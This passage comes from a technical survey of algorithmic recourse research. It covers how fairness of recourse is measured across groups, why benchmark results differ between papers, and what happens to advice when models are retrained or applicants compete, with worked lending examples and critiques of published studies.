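| Adult, neural network | – | – | 100% (0.98) | 100% (0.96) | 9% (0.66) | 97% (0.03) |
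| Adult, XGBoost | – | – | 100% (0.98) | >99% (0.96) | 10% (0.70) | 66% (0.30) |
| Adult, LightGBM | – | – | 100% (0.97) | >99% (0.93) | 4% (0.28) | 83% (0.35) |

SOGAR had the best combined score in all 12 cases, and on the German credit data it came close to GLANCE's success rates while requiring much smaller changes. But the solution with the best combined score can still leave many people refused. On Adult with XGBoost, SOGAR's advice failed for 34% of people, while GLANCE's failed for fewer than 1%. SOGAR still scored better because one failure counts the same in the score as moving one person from the bottom of the population to the top on some feature. A lender that had to offer nearly everyone recourse could choose another tree from the front, but it would require larger changes, and the comparison doesn't report how much larger.

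The comparison also favoured SOGAR, which directly minimises the two quantities in the score. SOGAR's score came from the best of thousands of trees, while each rival method produced one answer and was designed for other goals. GLANCE and GLOBE-CE are meant to get everyone approved and were not designed to keep percentile shifts small.

A change with a small percentile shift can still be hard to make. If nine people in ten have no investment income, someone with none is already counted at the 90th percentile, so acquiring the largest investment income in the data is a shift of only 0.1. An average shift of 0.03 on the Adult dataset could therefore still include actions that are hard to carry out.

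SOGAR took about half a minute on German credit and up to 21 minutes on Adult, using a powerful graphics card. Without the card, it needed more than an hour on both Adult and the bank data. Deeper trees took much longer and brought little benefit, as these results for Adult with LightGBM show:

| Maximum groups | Features an action can change | Success rate | Average cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
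| 4 | 3 | 80% | 0.37 | 51 seconds |
| 8 | 3 | 83% | 0.35 | 21 minutes |
| 16 | 3 | 83% | 0.33 | 4.4 hours |
| 8 | 2 | 56% | 0.40 | 9 minutes |

Limiting actions to two features hurt results far more than halving the number of groups. Many people in the Adult dataset evidently need to change three features at once. A reader who looks only at how simple the tree is can miss this when the list of groups is short.

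A user can also stop the search early and take the best trees found so far. On the bank data with LightGBM, the search reached a combined score of 0.28 after ten seconds and 0.25 after the full run of nearly three minutes. On Adult, SOGAR had found nothing after a minute, but its score after 200 seconds was 0.55, close to the final 0.52.

### An audit of the census model

Chatzis and colleagues used SOGAR to check whether the LightGBM model for Adult made recourse harder for women. The model gave the unfavourable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. They divided the men's rate by the women's to get 0.64, and compared this with the four-fifths rule of thumb for discrimination. The rule normally compares rates of favourable outcomes, which are 13.5% for women and 44.9% for men. The ratio of those rates is 0.30, which is a wider gap than they report.

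SOGAR found 4,142 trees on the Pareto front. In 96.4% of them, the combined score was worse for women than for men. Averaged over all the trees, the results were:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 67% | 60% |
| Average cost | 0.116 | 0.094 |
| Combined score | 0.788 | 0.696 |

The pattern was almost the same on people whose records SOGAR had not used, with women worse off in 95.9% of the trees.

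The 96.4% is a share of trees, many of which no lender would choose. The average tree leaves about two-thirds of women and three-fifths of men refused. Among the trees that get most people approved, the failure rate was lower for women than for men, although women's average cost was usually higher. Chatzis and colleagues argue that GLANCE and GLOBE-CE would understate the disparity because they produce only answers that get most people approved, where the overall gap is smaller. But an auditor who wants to know what women must do to be approved has good reason to care most about the summaries under which they are approved.

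Chatzis and colleagues also conclude that a gap across the whole front must come from the model's decision boundary. This doesn't follow, because men and women in the same leaf share an action, and SOGAR chooses the action that suits the leaf as a whole. Men make up 56% of the people with an unfavourable prediction, so shared actions may suit them better even if women have equally easy actions of their own. Running SOGAR separately for each sex would help distinguish a biased model from a summary that fits one group badly. The paper does warn against relying on SOGAR alone, partly because it can fail to separate bias in the data from bias in the model.

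### Why the same method gets different scores

Published success rates for the same method on the same dataset can differ by 50 percentage points. All results in this table are for neural networks, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across data splits.

| Method and data | Source | Success rate | Limit on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS, COMPAS | Rawal and Lakkaraju | 99.37% | 20 rules |
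| AReS, COMPAS | Ley and colleagues | 51% | 20 rules |
| Fast AReS, COMPAS | Ley and colleagues | 64% | 20 rules |
| Fast AReS, COMPAS | Kavouras and colleagues | 55.0 ± 0.9% | 4 actions |
| Fast AReS, COMPAS | Kavouras and colleagues | 63.0 ± 1.6% | 8 actions |
| GLOBE-CE, HELOC | Ley and colleagues | 93% | 1 direction, 1,000 distances |
| GLOBE-CE, HELOC | Kavouras and colleagues | 42.7 ± 47.0% | 4 distances |
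| GLOBE-CE, HELOC | Kavouras and colleagues | 84.3 ± 19.3% | None on the number of actions |

The limit on the summary explains most of the difference for GLOBE-CE. Without a limit, Kavouras and colleagues got 84.3%, and the variation between splits could easily explain the remaining gap to 93%. With four distances, the average was 42.7% with a standard deviation of 47 points, so GLOBE-CE must have worked for nearly everyone in some of the five splits and almost nobody in others. Ley and colleagues used a single split, so they could not have seen this variation.

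The limit also explains the two results for Fast AReS. Eight actions gave 63% and twenty rules gave 64%, so the lower figure of 55% comes from allowing only four.

Both papers allowed 20 rules, so the rule limit can't explain why AReS fell from 99.37% to 51%. The models may account for part of the drop. Rawal and Lakkaraju explained a three-layer network trained on half of the data, while Ley and colleagues explained a five-layer network trained on 80% of a smaller, filtered version. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's tests on COMPAS, changing only the model, from a neural network to a random forest, lowered the success rate from 99% to 72%.

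The search differed too. Rawal and Lakkaraju considered any combination of conditions that at least 1% of people met. Ley and colleagues don't give their threshold for COMPAS, but their tests of the original AReS on German credit and HELOC used thresholds between 17% and 39%, which exclude far more candidate rules. They also left out some steps of the final search. A stronger emphasis on low cost is an unlikely cause, because they gave cost no weight when tuning AReS. The papers don't vary the model and the search separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

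Overfitting is also unlikely to be the main reason. Both papers scored the rules on the people used to construct them, and Ley and colleagues found similar results on new people.

Reported costs are even less comparable across papers than success rates. Rawal and Lakkaraju used randomly generated judgments of how hard each feature is to change. Ley et al. and Kavouras et al. counted steps between ranges of a feature's values, and averaged only over people whose action succeeded. Chatzis et al. measured percentile shifts and included people whose action failed.

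These choices can reverse the ranking of two methods. On German credit with XGBoost, Kavouras and colleagues found that both C-GLANCE and CET got everyone approved, at an average cost of 1.1 steps for C-GLANCE and 2.7 for CET. When Chatzis and colleagues measured cost by percentile shifts, which CET is designed to keep small, CET had a cost of 0.12 and GLANCE 0.50. CET's success rate was only 75% in that test, so the different cost measure is not the only reason for the reversal.

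### A benchmark with the same models for everyone

CEL, the benchmark that Furman and colleagues released in July 2026, removes many of these differences. It applies 14 methods to the same models and the same splits of 18 datasets, with the same data preparation and measures.

Ten of the methods explain individual decisions. Most of those that work on classifiers produced valid counterfactuals for nearly everyone, although CADEX was less reliable on data that mix numbers and categories. DiCE changed the fewest features. SACE, which draws on past cases, produced much more distant counterfactuals than CADEX. Average running times ranged from 12 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP, which steers its changes towards typical cases.

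PPCEF's good results warrant some caution because two of CEL's four authors also helped develop PPCEF. CEL also estimates plausibility with a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that PPCEF uses to find its counterfactuals, so PPCEF might rank lower under a different estimate of plausibility.

Among the methods for groups, GLANCE got far more people approved than T-CREx, which agrees with the results of Chatzis and colleagues. The counterfactuals T-CREx did find were closer to the original records and more plausible. GLANCE also got nearly everyone approved when Furman and colleagues restricted it to a single group, but it then needed larger changes, as the result on single actions suggests.

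AReS got only 17% of people approved on the Adult dataset. Furman and colleagues attribute this to its search for one fixed change that suits the whole population, but AReS can give different rules to different subgroups. If they ran it with a single rule, the test was unfair. Even so, Kavouras and colleagues allowed Fast AReS up to eight actions on the same dataset and got success rates of only 7% to 14%, so a few more rules would probably not have helped much.

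## Measuring whether recourse is harder for some groups, 2019 to 2026

SOGAR's audit of the census model measured recourse bias by comparing failure rates and average percentile shifts. Researchers have proposed several other measures since 2019, and these can give different answers about which group is worse off.

### Equal refusals at unequal distances

Most fairness tests compare decisions, for example by checking whether a lender refuses the same share of each group. Suppose the example lender, which approves at a score of 50, receives four applications from each of two groups.

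| Group | Scores | Refused | Points short | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46, 48, 52, 54 | 2 of 4 | 4 and 2 | 3 |
| B | 38, 44, 56, 62 | 2 of 4 | 12 and 6 | 9 |

Both groups have the same average score and refusal rate, but refused people in group B are three times as far from approval as those in group A.

von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a general version. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are spread twice as widely. A model that approves everyone above the average refuses half of each group, and it may do so without making a single mistake. Yet the average refused person is 0.8 units short in one group and 1.6 in the other.

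### Average distance to the boundary

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, gave the first formal definition of equal recourse. For a refused person with the record x, let r(x) be the distance to the nearest record that the model approves. Then

gap = | average r(x) of refused people in A − average r(x) of refused people in B |

and recourse is equal if the gap is zero or below a small tolerance. In the table above, measured in points, it is 6.

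Closing the gap requires changing the model, because members of group A could ignore harder advice and take an easier route. Gupta and colleagues therefore added the gap to the training objective of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the cases on either side. For other models, they estimated distances with LIME and retrained the model with less weight on the refused people who were furthest away, which lets the boundary move towards them.

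The tests used four public datasets, with groups defined by sex, age or marital status. For SVMs with curved boundaries, the gap fell by 51% to 100% on the training data but only by 23% to 55% on new people. For SVMs with straight boundaries, it fell by 0% to 29% on new people. Most of these tests used only 1,000 records, which may be why the gap fell less on new people. The SVMs lost at most 1% in accuracy, while retraining other models sometimes lowered theirs by about 7%.

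The loss of accuracy can be much larger. When von Kügelgen and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with a straight boundary, it was 66% to 68% accurate, compared with 87% to 90% for an ordinary SVM. On data with a curved boundary, the loss was less than one percentage point.

A lender can also reduce the gap without helping anyone. Suppose a new model lowers one group B applicant's score from 56 to 49.9 and changes nothing else. Group B's average shortfall drops from 9 to about 6 because the lender now refuses this applicant, who is very close to approval. The gap halves, so an auditor also has to check refusal rates.

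### When the same raise has different effects

Suppose two refused applicants from different groups are both 10 points short, and both plan to raise their income. One saves £200 of each extra £1,000, as in Ana's example, so needs about £7,140 more income. The other saves none of the extra income, because members of that group usually support relatives, and needs £10,000 more. The distance measure shows no gap between them.

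Von Kügelgen and colleagues replaced r(x) with c(x), the cost of the easiest action once its effects on other features are included. Their group measure compares the averages of c(x), as before. They also defined a measure for individuals:

individual gap = largest value of | c(person) − c(same person in another group) |

The method finds "the same person in another group" by keeping u, the part of each feature that its causes don't explain, fixed and recalculating everything that group membership influences.

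The group and individual measures can give opposite results. Suppose everyone has a hidden trait that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded feature equals the trait in group A and is the opposite value in group B, and the model approves people whose recorded feature is 1. It refuses half of each group, and all the refused people are equally far from approval, so the group gap is zero. But each of them would have been approved as a member of the other group.

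A model has no individual gap if it uses only features that group membership doesn't influence, provided that both groups can take the same actions and find them equally hard. In simulations, this restriction lowered accuracy from around 90% to between 58% and 67%. Replacing the excluded features with the u terms restored the accuracy, but the simulations used the true values of the u terms, which a real lender would have to estimate.

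Von Kügelgen and colleagues then audited an income model trained on the Adult census data. They took ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of eight groups, defined by sex, age and nationality. The largest gap between groups was 0.89 when measured by distance and 33.32 when measured by causal cost. The largest individual gap, 61.5, was for a foreign woman aged 38 or over who worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her easiest action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Had she been an American man, the easiest action would have been to attend professional school and take a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5.

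Much of that gap comes from the units. The figure of 67 is 92 − 25, so each extra weekly hour counts as 1, while going from some college to professional school counts as only about 5 or 6. The difference in advice is better evidence of a problem, since hardly anyone can work 92 hours a week.

### Separating the chance of success from its cost

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, argued that an average cost hides too much. Their method, FACTS, applies several tests to many small subgroups. Let s(c, G) be the share of refused people in group G who can gain approval through an action that costs at most c.

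| Test | Groups A and B have equal recourse if |
|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | s(any cost, A) = s(any cost, B) |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | s(c, A) = s(c, B) for a chosen c |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | the smallest c for which s(c, G) ≥ φ is the same for both |
| Equal choice for recourse | equally many actions work for at least a share φ of each group |
| Fair trade-off | the largest value of \|s(c, A) − s(c, B)\| over all c is 0 |
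| Equal conditional mean recourse | the average cost is the same among people who can succeed |

Kavouras and colleagues show how two of these measures can conflict, using ten employees whom a model rejects for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The average cost of recourse is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, so the second seems worse off. But if actions that have a cost above 2 are unrealistic, only 60% of the first group can succeed, compared with 80% of the second. Costs of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for the first group and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 for the second would produce these figures, with the second group's average higher only because of the person whose cost is 6.

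Some of the tests also have a version in which everyone in the subgroup receives the same action, such as a training programme run by an employer. Two groups can differ on this version even when their individual costs are identical. In another part of the same example, one shared action works for two-thirds of one group and for nobody in the other.

To find subgroups, FACTS lists combinations of features shared by at least 1% of the refused people in each group. It takes candidate actions from common combinations among approved people and applies them to every member of a subgroup. It then ranks the subgroups by the size of the gap on each test.

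On the Adult data, FACTS compared men and women in 12,880 subgroups. This table counts the direction of bias among the tenth of subgroups that each test ranked as most unfair:

| Test | Biased against women | Biased against men |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | 1,040 | 39 |
| Equal choice, φ = 30% | 286 | 54 |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | 565 | 540 |
| Equal cost of effectiveness, φ = 70%, individual actions | 27 | 38 |

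An auditor could therefore report that the same model has a strong bias against women, almost no overall bias, or a slight bias against men. The first result is the most relevant to whether people can get a better outcome at all. For instance, among married full-time clerks, moving into management and working overtime would have changed the prediction for 72% of men, while no action would have changed it for as many as 70% of women.

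Changing the budget can also reverse which group the bias is against. In one subgroup of SSL, a dataset of risk scores from the Chicago police, the bias was 14 percentage points against white people when the budget was 1, but 15 points against Black people when it was 10.

### Findings that depend on a few people

On the COMPAS reoffending data, one of the subgroups FACTS ranked as most unfair was defendants with a misdemeanour charge and one minor juvenile offence. Removing the juvenile offence changed the prediction for 43% of the white defendants and 28% of the Black defendants. FACTS gave this an infinite unfairness score because the test required an action that worked for at least 30% of each group, and no action did for the Black defendants.

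The published percentages match 3 of 7 white defendants and 5 of 18 Black defendants. One more success among the Black defendants would have removed the infinite score. Another top-ranked subgroup appears to contain 2 white and 6 Black defendants.

Kavouras and colleagues do give a way to check the trade-off test for chance. With n_A and n_B people in the two groups, the gap should be at least

√( −ln(α/2) × (n_A + n_B) ÷ (2 × n_A × n_B) )

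where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. At the usual 5%, groups of 7 and 18 need a gap of about 60 percentage points. For groups of two and six the formula gives 111 points, which is impossible, so no result from that subgroup could pass. Even with 100 people in each group, the gap has to be 19 points. The formula also assumes a single comparison, whereas FACTS ranked 995 subgroups on COMPAS, and some of them would show large gaps by chance.

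Measuring only large groups gives steadier estimates but could hide the people who are worst off. *FACEGroup* (2024) divided two groups into smaller clusters and found that the cluster of Black people in each group faced the greatest barriers to a favourable decision.

### Fairer advice and fairer models in 2026

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, tried to make the advice fair at both the individual and group levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to create a list of at most five actions for a population or a cluster within it. The program earns rewards for a high success rate, similar success rates in two groups and an equal number of useful actions for each. It loses reward for large changes.

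With all these goals combined, success rates on the Adult, SSL and Alzheimer's disease datasets were all above 91% and differed between groups by about two percentage points or less. But NICE, an existing method with no fairness goal, had no gap between groups because it succeeded for everyone on all three datasets.

The size of the changes differed more. On SSL, NICE's changes averaged 0.05 for one sex and 0.10 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the combined goals, the averages were 0.28 and 0.26. The gap narrowed, but both groups had to change much more. Part of the increase may come from assigning the same few actions to many people, whereas NICE gives each person a separate answer.

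The method's measure of individual fairness is also weaker than its name suggests. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe individual fairness as giving similar people similar advice, but their formula only counts how many people have at least one action that works. On SSL, they treated age at latest arrest as one of the two features that people could change.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, changed the model instead, as Gupta and colleagues had done, and also measured the effect on the lender's risk. On mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men even when the model passed standard tests of equal decisions. Penalising this gap during training cut it by more than half, while predictions changed modestly and expected losses stayed roughly stable. A causal version of the penalty cut the gap by more than 90% but increased expected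 losses. Both versions lowered the lender's risk-adjusted return, but it stayed positive.

The model was a logistic regression, which makes effort easy to calculate when no limit on the changes gets in the way:

effort = shortfall in the model's score ÷ a constant

The constant depends on the model's weights and on how hard each feature is to change. If actions have the same side effects for everyone, the causal version changes only the constant, so recourse is harder for the same group under both versions. The result can change when side effects differ between groups, as in the example of the two raises.

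### When equal costs are not equally hard

Measuring the difficulty of a change without considering who is making it can hide a group's disadvantage. If employers are less willing to promote women, moving from the 40th to the 50th percentile of income is harder for a woman than for a man, but an audit based on percentile shifts counts the two moves as equal. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also point out that their guarantee of individual fairness no longer holds if law or custom keeps a group out of certain jobs or qualifications.

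Kavouras and colleagues reply that the tests for equal effectiveness and equal choice don't use costs, and that FACTS assigns an action the same cost for everyone in a subgroup, so a badly chosen cost affects both groups equally. The first reply is stronger, because an action that works for fewer women than men does so whatever cost it is assigned. But these tests still count actions that people can't take, such as removing a past juvenile offence. The second reply doesn't help if an action is harder for one group, because assigning everyone the same cost hides that difference.

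A developer can also make an audit fail deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites work showing that developers can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look fair to an auditor.

Even an accurately measured gap doesn't prove unfair treatment. Fang and colleagues accept that one group's refused applicants may be further from the threshold for reasons that affect repayment. They treat the gap as a reason to look for another model that reduces it without losing much accuracy.

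Some people object that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged groups. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the original standard was right. Their reply is fair for many real models, but it doesn't apply to the example with two income distributions, where the model made no mistakes. In that example, the lender could equalise recourse perfectly only by approving everyone or nobody.

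For such cases, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest changing people's circumstances instead of the model. They simulated a subsidy of 1.5 units for everyone in the more widely spread group who was more than 1.5 units short. It would change no decisions, but it would reduce that group's average shortfall from 1.6 to about 0.9, close to the other group's 0.8.

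## What happens when models change and many people follow the advice, 2020 to 2026

The success rates in earlier sections assume that people reapply to the same model and follow the advice exactly, and that nobody else's actions affect their chances. From 2020, researchers tested what happens when these assumptions fail.

### Advice that expires when the model is updated

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model and found recourse for everyone it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type on newer or different data and measured the percentage of improved records that the second model rejected. The table gives these percentages first for Wachter and colleagues' method, then for AR, the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues. A dash means the method found no recourse to test.

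| Model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | School grades, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, after data corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98%, 97% | 66%, 77% | 4%, 8% |
| Linear SVM | 100%, 3% | 100%, 90% | 0%, 100% |
| Random forest | 1%, 0% | 76%, – | 37%, 35% |
| XGBoost | 0%, 0% | 57%, – | 24%, 8% |
| Small neural network | 91%, 19% | 50%, – | –, – |
| Large neural network | 0%, 0% | 30%, – | 0%, 0% |

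On the bail data, the second logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the first, yet it rejected almost everyone who had followed the advice. Many of the figures are close to 0% or 100%, probably because nearest counterfactuals all lie on or just beyond the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary invalidates nearly all of them or almost none, depending on its direction. The school figures are weaker evidence about ordinary updates, since they come from about 250 students and no school would replace a Jordanian model with a Kuwaiti one. Causal recourse didn't solve the problem, because on the credit data it failed for 96% of people with a random forest, though for nobody with logistic regression.

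Rawal and colleagues also proved that, under simple assumptions, when one person has two options, the easier one is more likely to fail after the model is updated. The harder option is safer because it takes the person further past the boundary. Ben has to earn £22,000 more and Cara only £1,000 more, but his extra effort doesn't make his advice safer than hers, because both end up exactly on the threshold.

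### Paying for a safety margin

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which looks for advice that would survive the worst plausible update:

minimise over x″, maximise over δ in Δ: loss(f_{w+δ}(x″), approval) + λ · c(x, x″)

Here w stands for the model's weights, δ for a change to them, and Δ for the set of changes considered plausible, such as moving each weight by up to 0.1. The loss penalises a suggested record x″ that falls short of approval, and c is the cost of reaching it from the original record x. ROAR alternates between finding the change in weights that most increases the loss for the current suggestion and adjusting the suggestion to do better under those weights. For nonlinear models, it uses a linear approximation from LIME.

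The example lender's weights are 1 for income, 2 for savings and −1 for debt. If each can move by 0.1, the worst case for Ana is 0.9, 1.9 and −1.1. She would then need an income of £56,560 to score 50 with her savings and debt unchanged. Her safety margin is £6,560 on top of the original £10,000, and she gains nothing from it if the lender doesn't change the model.

This table shows how often advice still worked after real changes in the data. The number in brackets is the average total change to a person's features that the advice required.

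| Model and change | Wachter and colleagues | AR | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, corrected credit data | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Logistic regression, business loans over time | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Logistic regression, students at another school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |
| Neural network, corrected credit data | 47% (0.55) | 31% (0.38) | 72% (1.83) |
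| Neural network, business loans over time | 52% (3.78) | 65% (1.39) | 97% (4.90) |
| Neural network, students at another school | 48% (10.09) | 83% (9.02) | 97% (21.05) |

ROAR's advice was much more durable, but with logistic regression its cost was two to almost four times that of AR's advice. Upadhyay and colleagues understate this increase when they write that ROAR doesn't substantially increase costs. They also proved an upper limit on the extra cost, but at 95% confidence one term of that limit is about 1.2 times the greatest distance between any two records, so the limit rules out very little.

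The applicant bears the burden of this margin, although the lender decides when to update the model. A lender that honours its old terms for a set period, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, takes on the risk itself.

### Missed targets and equally good models

*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists two kinds of robustness besides robustness to model updates. Similar people should get similar advice, and the advice should still work if people make small errors in following it. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, give the example of a person who tries to raise a credit score by 50 points and manages 40 or 60. They describe a method by Pawelczyk, one of the developers of C-CHVAE, and colleagues that estimates the chance that such a miss leads to refusal and lets people choose how much extra effort to make to reduce it. Suppose Ana's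 eventual income varies around her target with a standard deviation of £2,000. If she aims for £50,000, she has a 50% chance of approval. For a 90% chance, she must aim for about £52,560.

A lender can end up with a different model even if it retrains on the same data, because training usually involves random choices and many models fit the data about equally well. Suppose a second model computes 0.8 × income + 4 × savings − debt and also approves at 50. Like the first, it refuses Ana, Ben and Cara, so their current records don't favour either model. But if Ana raises her income to £50,000, the second model gives her 46 and refuses her again. Both models would approve her if she earned £55,000 or saved another £5,000. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, cite three studies in which retraining on the same data invalidated earlier advice.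 They also cite several methods that look for recourse that different models agree on.

### Three qualified applicants and one loan

Now suppose that the model never changes and that Ana, Ben and Cara all reach exactly 50, but the lender has money for only one loan. If the lender picks one of them at random, each has a one-in-three chance. If Ana earns an extra £1,000 to be safe, she gets the loan and the threshold is in effect 51. The advice would have been correct if only one of them had followed it, but it is wrong for at least two of them when all three do.

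Fonseca and colleagues simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. They started with 100 artificial applicants, gave places to the ten highest scorers in each round, and added 8 to 12 newcomers per round. Refused applicants could improve their scores and try again. The researchers measured

recourse reliability = people who reached the previous threshold and got a place ÷ people who reached the previous threshold

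counting only those who had acted on advice. In the version where people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing, reliability fell over time under every setting. It was close to zero when at least about half of the refused applicants acted in each round and nine or more newcomers arrived. In other versions, the threshold fell when there were fewer newcomers than places, so people got in but had worked harder than necessary. The applicants had two invented features, so the simulation shows how competition can break a promise but not how often it does so in real lending.

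A lender could anticipate the competition and tell people to aim for a higher score. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested this on four real datasets and two artificial ones, usually with places for 40% of the population. Telling everyone to reach the old threshold required effort from applicants but produced hardly more acceptances than doing nothing. Jabbari compared two remedies. The first gives everybody the same higher target score, which each person reaches in the way easiest for them. The second gives each applicant a personal target and advises some not to try.

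Personal targets achieved the highest success rates, but a common target often achieved low and medium rates at a lower cost. In one test on Californian census data, both approaches got about 51% of refused people accepted, at an average cost of 1.11 with personal targets and 0.61 with a common one. Advising some people not to try prevented a lot of wasted effort. In one artificial population, removing that advice raised the average cost by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised the success rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Such advice also raises a fairness problem, because on the Adult data the method encouraged 84% of the eligible men to try but only 67% of the eligible women.

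No target can create more places. If there are places for 40% of people, at most two-thirds of the refused 60% can succeed, and each who does displaces someone who would otherwise have been accepted. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) extends the problem to several providers with limited resources and considers giving priority to the people with the worst outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) looks for advice that should lead to acceptance within a set number of rounds. In its simulation, people are more likely to give up after repeated failures or when the required changes are large.

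### Fifty rounds of advice and retraining

Competition raises the standard, but retraining on people who have followed advice can lower it. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) ran 50 rounds. In each round, 5% of the people with an unfavourable prediction moved to a counterfactual, and the model was then retrained on the new data, with everyone who had moved labelled as a good case. Training on many "good" borrowers just above the boundary leads a model to approve people just below it, so the boundary gradually shifts towards riskier applicants.

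The models became less accurate on people outside their training data. On credit-card default data, the average F-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by more than 10 percentage points. On one artificial dataset, the final model classified nearly a quarter of people differently from the original. All five search methods caused such shifts.

Altmeyer and colleagues call this an external cost, because a change that is easy for one applicant can leave the lender and later applicants worse off. The lender may then stop offering advice. The researchers tried three remedies: setting a stricter threshold for counterfactuals, penalising counterfactuals that fit the current model badly, and moving counterfactuals closer to the average approved case. All three reduced the drift on artificial data but worked less well on real data, and they require people to change more.

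Much of the drift depends on recording everyone who moved as a good case. A real lender would eventually see which of them defaulted and could correct the model, though defaults may take years to appear.

### When recourse raises the error rate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, asked whether offering recourse makes a lender's decisions more or less accurate. They considered two extremes. In the "compliant" case, a person who changes their record becomes as likely to repay as others with the new record. In the "defiant" case, changing the record has no effect on the person's chance of repaying.

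Let A be the share of all applicants who are refused and act on the advice, and G the share who are refused, act on it, and would have repaid even without changing. If the model is as accurate as possible and the advice takes people exactly to its boundary, then

- compliant case: new error rate = old error rate + A/2 − G
- defiant case: new error rate = old error rate + A − 2G

The most accurate model refuses only people who are more likely to default than to repay, so G is less than half of A and the error rate rises in both cases. It rises because the advice moves people from a region where the model's predictions are fairly certain to the boundary, where the chance of repayment is 50%.

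If a lender refuses 100 people, of whom 10 would have repaid, it makes 10 mistakes. If all 100 then move to the decision boundary and get loans, 50 default in the compliant case and 90 in the defiant case. In an example with two overlapping bell-shaped groups, Fokkema and colleagues found that the error rate rose from about 12% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case.

Similar results have been proved for models that are only nearly optimal. In tests on real data, where another model estimated people's true chances, the error rate usually rose. On census data with Wachter and colleagues' method, it rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for a model that adds up many small trees. On a credit dataset where only 7% of cases were unfavourable, the results varied too much to support a conclusion.

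Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form isn't reliable enough for general use. The defiant case supports this more clearly than the compliant one, because an error rate doesn't measure the lender's profit or whether people become better able to repay. A 50% threshold makes sense for a lender that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. In the compliant case, 50 of the 100 people repay and 50 default, so this lender breaks even, just as it would by refusing them all, and 40 more people have become able to repay. In the defiant case, the lender has 80 more defaults than repaid loans, and nobody has become more likely to repay.

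A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its threshold in advance. If everyone within 10 points of approval will make up the difference, the lender in the example can raise its threshold from 50 to 60. People who scored 50 to 59 must then do extra work to get the same loan, and Ana, who scored 40, still can't get one. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some types of model, everyone gets the same decision under this strategy as they would without recourse. The extra work is pointless in the defiant case, while in the compliant case it benefits the lender because the same people get loans but default less often.

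### Improving one's prospects or only one's record

Whether advice still works after a model is retrained also depends on whether following it improves the outcome the model predicts. König and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a model to screen applicants for software engineering jobs. The model favours a master's degree and frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes a person more qualified, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of being qualified, and a simple tool can fake it with automatic daily updates. If many people use such tools, activity will no longer indicate skill, and the next model will reject them.

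Researchers call the first kind of change improvement and the second gaming. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word "gaming" because people may follow such advice in good faith, unaware that it does not improve their prospects.

König and colleagues call a method performatively valid if the best possible model, retrained on any mixture of old applicants and people who followed the advice, still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted. They proved that, if no hidden factor influences several variables at once, only two things can break this:

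1. **The advice changes an effect of the outcome,** such as GitHub activity.
2. **An effect of the outcome influences who gets advice or what it recommends.** The people who act then differ from others with the same record in ways that the new record hides.

Even advice to get a degree can fail because of the second problem. In one of their examples, each applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly from 0 to 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.55, and people with a degree are qualified if theirs exceeds 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The model therefore rejects exactly the people without a degree whose autonomy is 0.55 or less.

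If these people all get degrees, their records look the same as those of earlier graduates. But 55% of the earlier graduates are qualified, compared with 18% of the new ones, whose autonomy lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Once people who followed the advice make up 20% of the data, fewer than half of the people with such records are qualified, and the retrained model refuses the whole group.

König and colleagues recommend improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR), which some of them had introduced earlier. It solves this problem:

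minimise over a: cost(a; x), subject to P(qualified after a | x) ≥ t

Ordinary causal recourse has the same form but requires a high probability that the model will accept the person, rather than that the person will be qualified. With t at 50%, ICR wouldn't recommend the degree in the example above if it estimated the 18% correctly. A high t also deals with the problem Fokkema and colleagues found. If the 100 refused borrowers all reached a 90% chance of repaying, approving them would produce 10 mistakes, as many as refusing them did.

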